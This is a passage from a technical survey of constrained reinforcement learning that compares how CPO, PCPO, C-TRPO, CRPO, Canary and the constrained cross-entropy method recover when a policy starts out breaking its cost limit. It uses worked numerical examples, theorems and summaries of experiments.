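with ε defined as before. The predicted change is negative, so the cost is certain to fall only if the predicted reduction is larger than the last term. With the settings of Achiam and colleagues, γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, that term is about 5,600 times ε. Even if ε is only 0.01, it comes to 56, while the cost limits in their circle tasks were 5 and 10. A predicted reduction of a few units is therefore no proof that the cost will fall at all.

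In practice the cost usually does fall, because the bound is so loose. But no theorem establishes how many recovery steps a policy that starts far above the cost limit will need, or whether they will reach the limit at all. Recovery steps can also get stuck at the rough path, where the search for the robot at the ravine stopped, because a trust region around that policy contains no better policy.

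### Projecting back onto the limit

Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, object that CPO's recovery step can make slow progress towards a feasible policy. Their algorithm, PCPO, has no separate recovery phase. Every update consists of a reward step followed by a projection. The reward step is the ordinary TRPO step:

Δ_R = √( 2δ / (gᵀH⁻¹g) ) · H⁻¹g

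PCPO then moves to the nearest point that satisfies the linearised constraint. The total change is

Δ = Δ_R − max( 0, (c + bᵀΔ_R) / (bᵀL⁻¹b) ) · L⁻¹b

The numerator c + bᵀΔ_R is the violation that the linear model predicts after the reward step. If it is negative, the projection does nothing. The matrix L determines how the projection measures distance when finding the nearest point, using KL divergence if L = H and Euclidean distance between parameters if L is the identity matrix.

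The formula has a value for any violation, however large, as long as b is not zero. CPO can also handle violations within reach of its trust region, so Yang and colleagues overstate the difference when they say that its update becomes infeasible whenever the current policy breaks the limit. In the two-parameter example, a violation of 0.5 is beyond that reach. CPO's recovery step is (−0.1414, 0), whereas PCPO moves by (−0.5, +0.1414), which removes the whole predicted violation in one update and keeps the full reward step.

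The trust region limits only the reward step, so the projection can be as long as it needs to be. When the policy is far from feasible, the projection may go well beyond the range where the linear model is reliable. At p = 0.8 in the two-action example, the reward step raises θ by 0.354 and the projection lowers it by 4.10. The net change is −3.75, the full straight-line step that CPO's trust region rules out, and it takes p to 0.086. The policy is feasible after one update, with only one batch collected at p = 0.8, and the excess cost is 60 units instead of 298. But later updates have to recover the return lost by overshooting.

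PCPO overshoots severely from p = 0.99. The violation is 0.79 and the slope is only 0.0099, so PCPO lowers θ by about 80. The probability of "fast" drops below 10⁻³², and in practice the agent will never choose it again. Without samples of "fast", the algorithm cannot learn that choosing it occasionally would be acceptable. CPO needs about 14 steps from the same start, but it stays in a range where both actions occur. Capping the length of the projection would prevent the collapse, but recovery would again take several updates.

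Yang and colleagues prove a bound for an update from an infeasible policy. It has the same form as CPO's, except that δ becomes

δ + c²/(2s)

When c is just large enough to trigger recovery in CPO, the second term equals δ, so the bound on the violation is weaker by a factor of only √2. At p = 0.8 the sum is 0.01 + 1.125 = 1.135, so the error term is more than ten times as large as for a feasible policy. The proof also assumes a small violation, because it uses a quadratic approximation to the KL divergence of the projection. In this example the actual divergence of the update is 1.20, above the proof's bound of 1.135. The guarantee is therefore most useful when CPO would need no recovery steps, or only one or two.

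The experiments favour PCPO more clearly. Yang and colleagues compared it with CPO on the circle and gather tasks from the CPO paper, and on two traffic problems in which the agent controls either traffic lights or a group of autonomous vehicles. They report 3.5 times fewer constraint violations and around 15% more reward on average. For the same improvement in reward, PCPO had 66 times less constraint violation than CPO when a simulated point moved in a circle, and 15 times less when the point gathered objects.

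All methods in that comparison used δ = 0.0001, a hundred times smaller than in the original CPO experiments. The smaller δ makes each CPO recovery step ten times shorter but does not limit PCPO's projection, so it probably accounts for part of the gap. The comparison also left out the learned term that CPO's designers had added to the cost. In a separate test with δ = 0.01, CPO learned to satisfy the constraint slightly faster without the line search, but the reward varied much more between runs.

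In the traffic-light task, PCPO with the KL projection violated the constraint more often than TRPO, which ignores the constraint. Yang and colleagues traced this to the calculation of H⁻¹b. Inverting H is impractical for a large network, so both PCPO and CPO approximate the product with conjugate gradients, an iterative method that stops after a fixed number of rounds. Ten rounds were too few in this task because H was ill-conditioned, meaning that the KL divergence grew far faster in some directions than in others. With twenty rounds, the approximation error was smaller and the agent met the constraint more often. CPO's recovery step follows the same vector, so if recovery stalls, it is worth increasing the number of rounds before concluding that the policy is at a local minimum.

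Using the distance between parameters instead of the KL divergence removes H from the projection. In the higher-dimensional tasks, this led to fewer total violations, probably because the estimate of H was poor, but the reward improved less steadily.

### A trust region that stops at the limit

CPO and PCPO both treat the cost limit as something separate from the trust region. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, build the limit into the trust region itself. Their algorithm, constrained trust region policy optimisation (C-TRPO), measures the distance to a new policy by the KL divergence plus a barrier term. Let m = d − C(πₖ) be the current margin and a the predicted change in cost. With the barrier function they use in their experiments, the distance is

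KL + β · [ a − (m − a) · log( m / (m − a) ) ]

and it is infinite for any policy whose predicted cost exceeds the limit. The parameter β > 0 sets the strength of the barrier. For small changes the bracket is about a²/(2m), so the trust region gets narrower in the cost direction as the margin shrinks, while changes that leave the cost alone are as easy as before. As β goes to zero, the update approaches CPO's.

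Unlike the log barrier in IPO, the barrier in C-TRPO does not change the objective, so it does not shift the best policy away from the limit. Milosevic and colleagues analyse an idealised version of C-TRPO with infinitely small steps and exact gradients. If this version starts from a safe policy, it stays safe and converges to the best feasible return, provided the policy class is rich enough. Real updates use estimated costs and finite steps, so a policy can still cross the limit.

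None of this works from an infeasible start. If m is negative, the logarithm is still defined for policies that remain above the limit, so a program may run without error. But the curvature of the trust region is H + βbbᵀ/m, and a negative m reduces it. In the two-action example with β = 1, the curvature at p = 0.8 falls from 0.16 to 0.117, which lets a reward step move about 17% further in the unsafe direction. At p = 0.3 the curvature is −0.23, so there is no trust region.

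C-TRPO therefore has its own recovery phase. It uses the same cost-only step as CPO, with the plain KL divergence as its measure of distance. CPO leaves recovery as soon as the limit d is within reach of one step, whereas C-TRPO starts recovery at any violation and continues until the cost has fallen to a chosen fraction of d. Milosevic and colleagues set that fraction to 0.8 in all their main experiments. After recovery, C-TRPO optimises reward until the cost rises above d, then starts recovery again and continues until the cost is back down to 0.8d.

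Hysteresis means using separate thresholds for switching on and off, as a thermostat does to avoid turning the heating on and off every few seconds. According to Milosevic and colleagues, C-TRPO without hysteresis can get stuck at the constraint surface when training starts from an unsafe policy. One possible reason is that, by the trust region formula, a policy that leaves recovery with very little margin has a trust region that is very narrow in the cost direction.

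In the two-action example, recovery has to bring p down to 0.16. The tenth cost-only step lowers p from 0.204 to 0.153, which ends the recovery phase. The next update maximises reward. With the plain KL trust region, it would raise p to 0.211, back above the limit, but the barrier term shortens the step, so p rises only to 0.181.

The lower threshold also guards against noisy estimates. With 100 runs, a policy at p = 0.25 passes a check against 0.16 only about 2% of the time, compared with 15% for a check against the limit itself. However, reaching the lower threshold takes a few more updates that do not optimize reward.

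Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other algorithms on four simulated navigation tasks and four locomotion tasks, with five runs of 10 million steps each. They measured violations during learning by cost regret, the sum of the cost above the limit over all policies in training. C-TRPO's return was competitive with the best, and its final policy was safe on average, whereas CPO's was not. C-TRPO's cost regret was about the same as PCPO's and well below that of the algorithms with the highest returns. The penalty method P3O had lower regret than C-TRPO, but also a lower return.

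A further test separated the effects of the barrier and the hysteresis. Hysteresis made CPO safer even without the new trust region. It also made C-TRPO safer, with a slight loss of return. The barrier had the larger effect, since C-TRPO without hysteresis had lower cost regret than CPO with it. Cost regret adds up violations from the first recovery and all later ones, so it does not show how much either change helps a policy that starts far above the limit. The barrier cannot help during the first recovery, because the algorithm doesn't use it until recovery is over.

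Both halves of the method depend on a good estimate of the cost. When Milosevic and colleagues added noise to the cost estimates for a simulated four-legged robot with a speed limit, the final reward dropped slightly and the cost regret rose with the amount of noise.

### Several agents with their own limits

In *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021) extend CPO to teams of agents that share one reward but have their own costs and limits. In their algorithm, MACPO, the agents update one after another, each accounting for the changes earlier agents have just made. As long as every agent's policy changes only slightly, each agent can check its limits using only its own surrogate costs. Gu and colleagues prove that, in the idealised version, the shared return never falls and every agent meets its limits at every iteration.

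That guarantee covers the first joint policy, so it assumes a feasible start. An infeasible start is also harder to repair in a team, because other agents' actions can push an agent over its limit. Gu and colleagues give the example of a car that runs a red light. The other cars may be in no immediate danger of hitting a pedestrian, but the resulting traffic can create hazards for them later. A recovery step for one of those other cars would change its own driving, although changing the policy of the car that ran the light may be more effective.

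## Deciding when to switch between constraint and reward

CPO and C-TRPO each use their own trust region to decide when to start or end recovery. Constraint-rectified policy optimisation (CRPO) instead compares the estimated cost with a threshold, and it works with any ordinary policy update. Xu, Liang and Lan (2021) prove that CRPO approaches the best feasible return from any starting policy, assuming accurate cost estimates. With ordinary batch sizes, however, the comparison is often wrong when the policy is close to the limit.

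### The CRPO rule

The designer chooses a number of updates T, a step size α and a tolerance η > 0. Each iteration then has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its return and each of its costs.
2. If every estimated cost is at most its limit plus η, add the policy to a list N₀ and take one step that increases the return.
3. Otherwise, pick any cost that is above its threshold and take one step that lowers it.

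After T updates, CRPO draws one policy at random from N₀, with equal probability, and returns it.

The steps can come from TRPO, PPO or any other unconstrained method. A reward step does not account for cost, so it can push the policy over the limit, in which case the next check triggers a cost step. The analysis uses the natural policy gradient, which is the gradient multiplied by H⁻¹. In the two-action example this product is always 1, so a reward step raises θ by α and a cost step lowers it by α. With α = 0.35, exact costs and no tolerance, eight cost steps take p from 0.8 to 0.196, after which p alternates between 0.257 and 0.196. With α = 0.035, recovery takes 80 steps, but p then alternates between 0.201 and 0.196.

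A simpler design would fix the share of cost steps in advance. In the two-action example, no fixed share works. If more than half of the steps lower cost, p drifts to 0, and if fewer than half do, it drifts to 1. With exactly half, p stays near its starting value of 0.8. A fixed share can work in richer problems, but it is hard to choose. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026) varied the share of cost updates in the CHPO algorithm and found that no setting had a consistent advantage across four tasks. The paper proposes a method that competes with CHPO, but this sensitivity is what we would expect from the two-action example.

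### The theorem

The main theorem covers policies with a separate parameter for every state and action, starting from any parameter values. With high probability,

J(π*) − E[ J(π_out) ] ≤ K/√T and E[ Cᵢ(π_out) ] − dᵢ ≤ K/√T for every cost i

where π* is the best feasible policy and the expectation is over the random draw from N₀. The constant K is of order √(|S||A|)/(1 − γ)^1.5, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The theorem sets η to the same order as these bounds and α in proportion to 1/√T. It also requires bounded rewards and costs, and a policy that keeps visiting every state and action, so that the algorithm can learn all their values. Reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² updates. Each update needs a number of rounds of value estimation that is itself roughly proportional to T, so the total effort grows as about 1/ε⁴.

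Xu and colleagues prove a similar result for a neural network with one hidden layer of m units, with an extra error of order m^(−1/8). Halving that error would take a network 256 times as wide. This version also assumes that a very wide network of the same kind can represent the value functions.

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) uses the same alternation when the transition probabilities are uncertain. The return of its policy converges to within a constant error of the best return, and this error is small when the uncertainty is small.

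### Why an infeasible start does no harm to the proof

The proof tracks the KL divergence from π* to the current policy, averaged over the states that π* visits. Call it D. Apart from errors that shrink with α and with better value estimates, the two kinds of step have these effects:

- a reward step lowers D by at least α · (J(π*) − J(π))
- a cost step lowers D by at least α · (C(π) − C(π*))

CRPO takes a cost step only if the estimated cost is above d + η, while the cost of π* is at most d. Each cost step therefore reduces the distance D to π* by at least about αη. Since D cannot be negative, a long enough run must include a reward step, so N₀ contains at least one policy. If reward steps make up at least half of the run, their average shortfall in return must be small. If they make up less than half, either the same bound holds or the policies in N₀ earn at least as much as π* on average.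 They can earn more than π* because the tolerance lets them exceed the cost limit slightly.

The argument never uses a policy that satisfies the constraint with slack, so CRPO does not require strict feasibility. It does require η to be positive and larger than the estimation error. Otherwise, a policy just above the limit could trigger cost steps that make no provable progress. The starting policy affects the bound only through the initial value of D. In the two-action example, raising p from 0.8 to 0.99 increases D from 0.83 to 3.19 but increases the full constant in η by only 30%.

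This guarantee depends on the natural gradient, so it doesn't contradict the ravine example, where ordinary gradient descent on cost left the robot stuck on the rough path. Ordinary gradient descent stops improving the robot's crossing skill as bridge crossings become rare, because the gradient is proportional to how often they happen. Multiplying by H⁻¹ cancels that factor. From the same start, with α = 0.1 and exact values, the robot's use of the bridge falls from 10% to a low of about 4%, but its crossing skill keeps improving. Eventually the bridge becomes the safer choice, and the cost reaches the limit after about 130 updates. This is much harder with estimated values, because at the low point only about four runs in a hundred provide any information about crossing.

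The theorem does not bound violations during recovery, because it covers only the policies in N₀, and policies that trigger cost steps are never added to that list. In the two-action example, the violations of all policies in the first recovery sum to about D/α, or 0.83/α. A smaller step size therefore improves the final guarantee but increases the total violation during recovery. To bring η down to 0.01, the theorem's constants require about 4.9 million updates with α ≈ 0.0003. Recovery from p = 0.8 then takes about 8,500 updates and, even with a single run per update, incurs about 2,600 units of excess cost. These constants are worst-case values that nobody would use in practice, but a practitioner who takes larger steps to recover faster loses the guarantee that the theorem gives for its own step size.

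CRPO draws its output from N₀ rather than returning the last policy of a run, which may have just failed its check. Every policy in N₀ has passed the check, so its cost exceeds the limit by at most η plus the estimation error. But the guarantee on return holds only on average over N₀, so an early policy that happened to be feasible may have a very low return.

Xu and colleagues tested CRPO with TRPO steps on the simulated balancing and swinging tasks Cartpole and Acrobot, each with two costs. Over ten runs per task, the costs settled almost exactly at their limits. They fell below the limits much faster than under a primal-dual method, which adjusts a multiplier gradually, even with the best of several learning rates for the multiplier. On Acrobot, tolerances from 0.5 to 10 gave almost the same learning curves. Since CRPO should settle near the limit plus the tolerance η, 10 units were probably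 a small amount for a task with 500-step episodes. By contrast, a tolerance of 0.2 would double the allowed cost in the two-action example.

### What noise does to the switch

Suppose the algorithm estimates the cost in the two-action example from 100 episodes. At p = 0.2, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/100) = 0.04. If the check requires an estimated cost of at most 0.2, a policy exactly at the limit fails it 44% of the time. A policy with a true cost of 0.12 fails only 0.7% of the time.

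How much a false alarm matters depends on what it triggers. In CRPO, it triggers a single cost step, which the next reward step can undo. With small steps, the errors largely average out. For α = 0.035, p fluctuates around the limit with a standard deviation of about 0.012, less than a third of the standard error of one check. For α = 0.35, p is at or below 0.15 about a fifth of the time and occasionally rises to 0.33. In a method with a full recovery phase, a false alarm can trigger many steps that ignore the reward.

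An unsafe policy can also pass the check by chance, which ends recovery too early. The risk is higher than for a single check, because the algorithm checks after every update and leaves recovery the first time a check passes. A policy at p = 0.25 passes one check about 15% of the time. If it stayed at p = 0.25 for ten checks, the chance of at least one pass would be about 80%.

Larger batches reduce both errors but cause more harm while the policy is infeasible. A sensible compromise is to use small batches while the violation is obvious and larger ones near the threshold.

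### Margins and separate thresholds

CRPO's tolerance η puts the threshold above the limit. A designer can add a safety margin by running CRPO with a tighter limit d, so that the threshold d + η is at or below the true limit. The theorem's comparison is then with the best policy that meets the tighter limit, so at least one such policy must exist. The shaped cost of Achiam and colleagues, which adds predicted accidents to the constraint, has a similar effect.

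In the two-action example, a margin of two standard errors is 0.08, so the target would be p = 0.12. The policy would then rarely appear to violate the true limit, but its return would fall from 0.2 to 0.12, a loss of 40%. In general, the loss is roughly the multiplier times the margin, and the multiplier here is 1. Where the agent can avoid hazards without giving up much reward, the multiplier is small and so is the loss. More data also reduces the loss by shrinking the margin. Two standard errors come to 0.04 with 400 episodes per check and 0.008 with 10,000.

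A single threshold at 0.12 would keep the true cost below 0.2 most of the time, but the algorithm would keep switching because the policy would hover around 0.12 and fail about half of its checks. Preventing this requires hysteresis, which means setting a lower threshold for leaving recovery than for entering it. If the algorithm enters recovery when the estimate exceeds 0.2 and leaves when it is at most 0.12, a policy that has just reached 0.12 has less than a 1% chance of re-entering recovery at the next check. A policy stuck at p = 0.25 passes the exit check only 0.1% of the time, so the chance of a premature exit within ten checks drops from 80% to 1%.

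Control engineers have long used hysteresis to prevent rapid switching. C-TRPO's exit at 0.8d is an example, as is the lower switch cost in *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023). *Eureka* (2026) uses hysteresis to stop noisy estimates from switching a system of AI agents between two modes.

The gap between the thresholds has to be wide compared with both the policy steps and the noise. With α = 0.35, two reward steps take p from 0.12 to about 0.22, and recovery soon starts again. With α = 0.035, the same climb takes about 17 updates. The average return over such a climb is about 0.16, so switching between the two thresholds loses about half as much reward as holding the policy at 0.12 would. A designer who cares only about the final policy can recover more of the loss by stopping near the top of a climb, provided a large enough batch confirms the policy is feasible.

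### Which condition to repair first

When several costs exceed their limits, CRPO may reduce any one of them. This works in the proof because π* meets every limit, so a step that reduces any cost over its limit brings the policy closer to π*. The order does matter, however, when one condition makes sense only after another holds.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, deal with a case like this. Their algorithm, Canary, limits the probability that the cost of a single run exceeds d, rather than only the average cost. Let ρ be the largest acceptable probability, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the cost of a run. Cantelli's inequality bounds the probability that a random quantity lies far above its mean, using only its mean and variance. It implies that the limit on the probability holds if μ ≤ d and

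B = (1/ρ − 1) · σ² − (d − μ)² ≤ 0

For ρ = 0.02, this means the mean must lie at least seven standard deviations below d. Under a normal distribution, about two would be enough. The extra distance makes the guarantee hold for every distribution with that mean and variance.

B is meaningful only if the mean cost is within the limit. Suppose the limit d is 10 and the cost per run has a mean of 18 and a standard deviation of 1. Then B = 49 − 64 = −15, which appears to satisfy the condition although almost every run exceeds the limit. Minimising B from this policy could push the cost further up, because (d − μ)² grows as the mean moves away from d in either direction. Canary therefore brings the mean within the limit first.

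Before each update, Canary computes the lowest mean cost that the surrogate predicts in the trust region. If this is above d, no policy in the region is predicted to meet the mean limit. Otherwise, Canary computes the lowest value of B among the policies in the region that meet the mean limit. These two numbers determine the update. In the table, E is the error term in CPO's violation bound, √(2δ) · γ · ε/(1 − γ)², with the discount factor for costs in place of γ.

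| What the trust region can reach | Update | Bound on the next mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| No policy that meets the mean limit | Minimise the mean cost | μ + E |
| The mean limit, but not B ≤ 0 | Minimise B while meeting the mean limit | d + E |
| Both conditions | Maximise return while meeting both | d + E, and a separate bound on B |

The first row is CPO's recovery step. If d = 10 and the trust region lets each update lower the mean cost μ by up to 2, Canary minimises the mean cost at μ = 13. At μ = 11.5, one update can bring the mean within the limit, so Canary starts reducing the tail of the cost distribution before the mean has reached 10. It returns to maximising the reward once one update can achieve B ≤ 0, for example near a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.

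None of the three updates guarantees that the limit on the probability will hold. The bound for the first row allows the mean cost to rise by E. While the mean is out of reach, Canary doesn't account for the spread of the costs. It could replace a cost of 12 in every run with a cost of 100 in 5% of runs and zero in the rest, because the mean falls from 12 to 5. The tail update would then have to undo this change.

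Tangri and Calliess add a weaker guarantee for the second and third rows. If μ exceeds d by more than σ/√(1/ρ − 1), which is σ/7 for ρ = 0.02, the policy provably breaks the limit on the probability. Both updates avoid that region as long as the new policy's σ is at least 7E, but a policy outside the region may still break the limit. All these bounds leave out estimation error, and they become infinite as the discount factor for costs approaches 1, the value used in the experiments.

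The experiments compared Canary with four algorithms on three simulated tasks, with ρ = 0.02 and 30 runs each. In EcoAnt a four-legged robot runs on a limited battery, in PointGoal a robot must reach a target while avoiding hazards, and in IcyLake the agent crosses a small grid with icy tiles. One of the four algorithms limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst 2% of runs, within a trust region, and another limits it with a multiplier. A third applies CPO directly to the frequency of runs above the limit, and the fourth, PPO, ignores the limit. The table gives the share of training runs whose average violation probability over the second half of training was at most 2%, followed by the average return.

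| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 100%, 81 | 87%, 4.0 | 87%, 0.67 |
| CVaR, trust region | 0%, 123 | 87%, 6.4 | 53%, 0.93 |
| CVaR, multiplier | 3%, 48 | 47%, 7.3 | 0%, 1.0 |
| CPO on violation frequency | 0%, 203 | 0%, 12.1 | 7%, 0.96 |
| PPO | 0%, 1321 | 0%, 69.0 | 0%, 1.0 |

Canary was the most reliable method overall, though the trust-region CVaR method matched it on PointGoal. Canary's advantage comes partly from less noisy estimates. If 2% of runs exceed the limit, a batch of 100 contains about two such runs, and a method that counts violations relies almost entirely on those two. Canary estimates the mean and variance from every run with a nonzero cost. This helps most when nearly every run has some cost, as in EcoAnt, where each movement drains the battery, and gives no advantage when costs are as rare as violations.

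The rest comes from Canary's large built-in margin. In EcoAnt its violation probability settled at 0.2%, a tenth of the 2% limit, and its return was 60% below CPO's. CPO exceeded the limit modestly, with violation probabilities of 3% to 6% across the three tasks. Tangri and Calliess gave CPO the 2% threshold without any margin, so the comparison does not show whether CPO with a target of, say, 1% would have been safe with a higher return than Canary. In EcoAnt and PointGoal, Canary's condition B ≤ 0 did not hold on average in any run, even late in training. The mean cost was typically about six standard deviations below the limit in EcoAnt and five in PointGoal, which is less than the required seven but was enough to keep most runs within the 2%.

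These experiments do not test the order of repair, since no version of Canary repaired the tail first or both conditions together. They give some evidence on the speed of recovery. In a further test on IcyLake with 500 runs per setting, the violation probability stayed at around 0.35 for a period that depended on the final threshold. It later fell from 0.3 to 0.1 in about 20,000 environment steps, regardless of the threshold.

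## Ranking sampled policies by constraint first

CPO and CRPO both improve a single policy and need an estimate of the direction that lowers its cost. The constrained cross-entropy method (CCE) works without gradients. It samples many policies, runs them all and moves towards the best ones. It ranks them by cost until enough are feasible, and by return after that. Wen and Topcu (2018), in *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, designed it for problems where the initial policy is infeasible and the algorithm may not have sampled a feasible one before.

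CCE needs only one cost value per policy, so the cost can depend on the whole trajectory, for example on whether the robot ever visited a certain place. CPO assumes the cost adds up step by step.

### The ranking rule

CCE keeps a probability distribution over the policy parameters θ, such as a Gaussian. The designer chooses the number of policies per round, n, and a fraction ρ. Each round has four steps:

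1. Draw n policies from the distribution and run each one to estimate its return and its cost.
2. If fewer than ρn of them are feasible, keep the ρn policies with the lowest cost.
3. Otherwise, keep the ρn feasible policies with the highest return.
4. Refit the distribution to the kept policies, weighting each by its return.

For a Gaussian, the refit takes the weighted averages of θ and θ² over the kept policies and mixes them with the old averages. The learning rate α is the share of the new averages in the mixture.

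The published pseudocode has a reversed inequality in step 3. It keeps policies whose cost is at or above d, although the text requires at or below, so code copied from it would keep only policies that are infeasible or exactly at the limit. The line is probably left over from the submitted version, which put a lower bound on the cost, according to the reviews that NIPS 2018 published with the paper.

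Wen and Topcu derive the rule from a surrogate objective. Let v be the parameters of the distribution, and let c_ρ be the cost that a fraction ρ of its policies do not exceed. Let U(π) be the return of a feasible policy and 0 for an infeasible one, and let u_ρ be the value of U that the top fraction ρ of policies reach. Then

L(v) = E[ J(π) · 1{C(π) ≤ c_ρ} ] if c_ρ > d

L(v) = E[ U(π) · 1{U(π) ≥ u_ρ} ] otherwise

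where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Returns have to be positive, so that every feasible policy has a higher U than every infeasible one. The return J(π) also appears in the first line, which applies during recovery. There, cost alone decides which policies to keep, but return decides how much each of them counts in the refit.

Maximising L directly would not enforce the limit. In the two-action example with ρ = 0.3, a narrow distribution around p = 0.8 has L ≈ 0.24, while one just below p = 0.2 has L ≈ 0.06. CCE still lowers the cost because it fixes the set of kept policies before computing each update.

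### One round on each side of the switch

Suppose a policy has a single parameter θ and one round produces these ten policies:

| Policy | θ | Cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 9 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 12 | 6 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 15 | 5 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 18 | 8 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 24 | 9 |
| 7 | 1.9 | 31 | 12 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 37 | 10 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 45 | 15 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 52 | 14 |

With ρ = 0.3, CCE keeps three of them. If the cost limit is 10, only policies 1 and 2 are feasible, so CCE keeps the three cheapest, which are 1, 2 and 3. Their weights are 1/9, 2/9 and 6/9. The average θ was 1.5, and a full refit (α = 1) moves it to

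(1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.9) / 9 ≈ 0.73

Without the weights it would move to 0.53. Policy 3 has the highest return, so it gets two thirds of the weight even though it is the only one of the three that breaks the limit.

If the limit is 20 instead, policies 1 to 5 are feasible. CCE now keeps the three with the highest return (5, 3 and 4), and the average θ moves to 1.16. Policy 9 has the highest return of all but is excluded because it is infeasible.

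With a limit of 12, exactly three policies are feasible and both rules keep the same three. The switch from ranking by cost to ranking by return is therefore gradual, as in CPO, and a wrong decision near the threshold only slightly changes which policies are kept.

The weights depend on how the designer transforms the return. Wen and Topcu replace the return with its exponential when it is not strictly positive. In the example with the limit of 10, this would give policy 3 about 98% of the weight and move the average θ only to 0.89. Adding 100 to every return would instead make the weights nearly equal and move the average to 0.54. A designer who wants recovery to depend almost entirely on cost can add such a constant.

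CCE has to run every policy it samples, including those it then rejects. It switches to ranking by return once a fraction ρ of the sampled policies meet the limit, so the others can still be infeasible. Half of the ten policies exceed the limit of 20 even after the switch, and the average cost of all ten is 24.9.

### How far the search can reach

A distribution that starts far from the feasible policies can become too narrow before it reaches them. In the two-action example, if θ starts with a mean of 1.39 (p = 0.8) and a standard deviation of 1, only about 0.3% of sampled policies are feasible. The example also assumes a very large number of policies in each round and omits the weighting by return, which would shorten the moves.

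With ρ = 0.3 and full refits, the first round lowers the mean by 1.16 standard deviations but also cuts the standard deviation to 0.51. Each later move is about half as long as the one before. The moves add up to at most 2.4, but the mean must fall by 2.77 to reach the limit, so the search ends at p ≈ 0.27, above the limit of 0.2.

Starting with a standard deviation of 2 solves the problem in one round, after which about a third of the policies are feasible. A lower learning rate also helps. With α = 0.3, the spread grows slightly each round, and more than 30% of the policies are feasible after six rounds.

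A wide distribution can also find policies that gradient descent misses. In the ravine example, gradient descent on cost left the robot on the rough path. Suppose the first round spreads its policies evenly over all values of q, the probability of choosing the bridge, and r, the probability of crossing it safely. The bridge is safer than the path when r is above 0.7, so the 30% of policies with the lowest cost are exactly those with r above 0.7. About 30% of that group meet the limit. A narrow distribution around the old starting point, q = r = 0.1, would contain no policies with r above 0.7, and the search could end on the rough path too.

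That example has only two parameters. A neural network has thousands, and no practical number of samples covers all the combinations.

### What the convergence result covers

Wen and Topcu compare CCE with the path that the distribution would follow if the samples were infinitely many and the steps infinitely small. Let m be the average, over the current distribution, of the statistics that define it. For a Gaussian, these are θ and θ². Let m_kept be the return-weighted average of the same statistics over the kept policies. The path then follows the ordinary differential equation

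dm/dt = m_kept − m

so the distribution comes to rest when the kept policies have the same weighted averages as the whole distribution. Wen and Topcu prove that, with probability 1, CCE settles into a set of distributions that this equation keeps returning to, if arbitrarily small disturbances are allowed. If the resting points are isolated from one another, CCE converges to one of them.

The search may converge to only a local optimum. None of the theorems guarantees that this point is feasible or bounds the number of rounds needed to recover feasibility. CRPO's theorem is stronger on both counts, but it applies to a narrower class of problems and assumes that cost adds up over steps.

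The proof has several conditions:

- The distribution belongs to a natural exponential family, which includes the Gaussian and gamma distributions, and never collapses to a single point.
- The number of policies per round keeps growing, while the learning rate falls to zero slowly enough that its sum is infinite.
- The policy parameters stay in a bounded set. Return and cost are bounded too, and the return stays above some positive minimum.
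- The differential equation has a unique solution from every start, and the cut-offs c_ρ and u_ρ are unique for every distribution.

u_ρ is not unique at the switch, where exactly a fraction ρ of the policies is feasible. Any value between 0 and the lowest feasible return then works as the cut-off. A successful recovery normally passes through this point, but the theorem as stated does not cover it. The gap looks harmless because all those values select the same feasible policies.

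### The navigation experiments

The 2018 experiments used one task, in which a simulated robot moves around an area with a goal region and a bad region. The robot senses the two regions only when they are close, but it always observes the direction of the goal. Each trajectory had 30 steps, and the policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 30 units. Wen and Topcu ran four experiments with different combinations of returns and constraints, five times each.

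| Experiment | Return | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time in the goal region or in a strip of the map | Reach the goal, where the run stops, in at least half of runs |
| 2 | Smallest distance to the bad region during the run | Visit the goal in at least half of runs |
| 3 | Same as 2 | Spend at least 5 steps in the goal on average |
| 4 | Same as 1 | Visit the goal without ever entering the bad region in at least half of runs |

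These constraints require the robot to accomplish something, so a policy that keeps it still is infeasible. In experiments 2 and 4, the cost depends on the whole trajectory.

CCE found feasible policies in all four experiments when it started from random infeasible policies. CPO either needed many more trajectories to find its first feasible policy or converged to an infeasible one, especially when the cost depended on the whole trajectory. TRPO, which ignores cost, did not satisfy the constraints.

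Wen and Topcu then repeated experiment 1 from feasible policies. CPO quickly left the feasible region and followed much the same path as before. CCE also left the region early, but it became feasible again much sooner than it had from an infeasible start. CCE may have left partly because it samples policies around the initial one, and some of them are infeasible.

In experiment 4, Wen and Topcu also gave TRPO a fixed penalty of 100 per unit of cost. The resulting policies were either infeasible or far inside the limit. CCE's final policy had a higher return than any feasible policy that TRPO or CPO found.

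The results favour CCE on this task, but they are weak evidence about larger problems. One NIPS reviewer called the single task perhaps the paper's largest weakness, and another asked for a comparison on CPO's own benchmarks. The second reviewer also suggested running the ordinary cross-entropy method on return minus a weighted cost and adjusting the weight slowly, which would show whether the ranking itself caused the improvement. The published paper includes neither comparison. *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a longer journal version, adds a linear control problem with a quadratic objective, where CCE reached the global optimum with high probability.

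Wen and Topcu expect CCE to need more samples than gradient-based methods, particularly in high-dimensional problems. CCE does not use earlier runs to predict how a new policy will perform, so it has to keep sampling good policies to make progress. The runs are independent, so doing them in parallel saves time, but it does not reduce the number of trajectories needed. Wen and Topcu think CCE is most useful for small low-level policies that get their intermediate goals from a higher-level policy. *Data Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* addresses the need for many samples with an off-policy version, which can learn from data that other policies collected.

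### Several constraints at once

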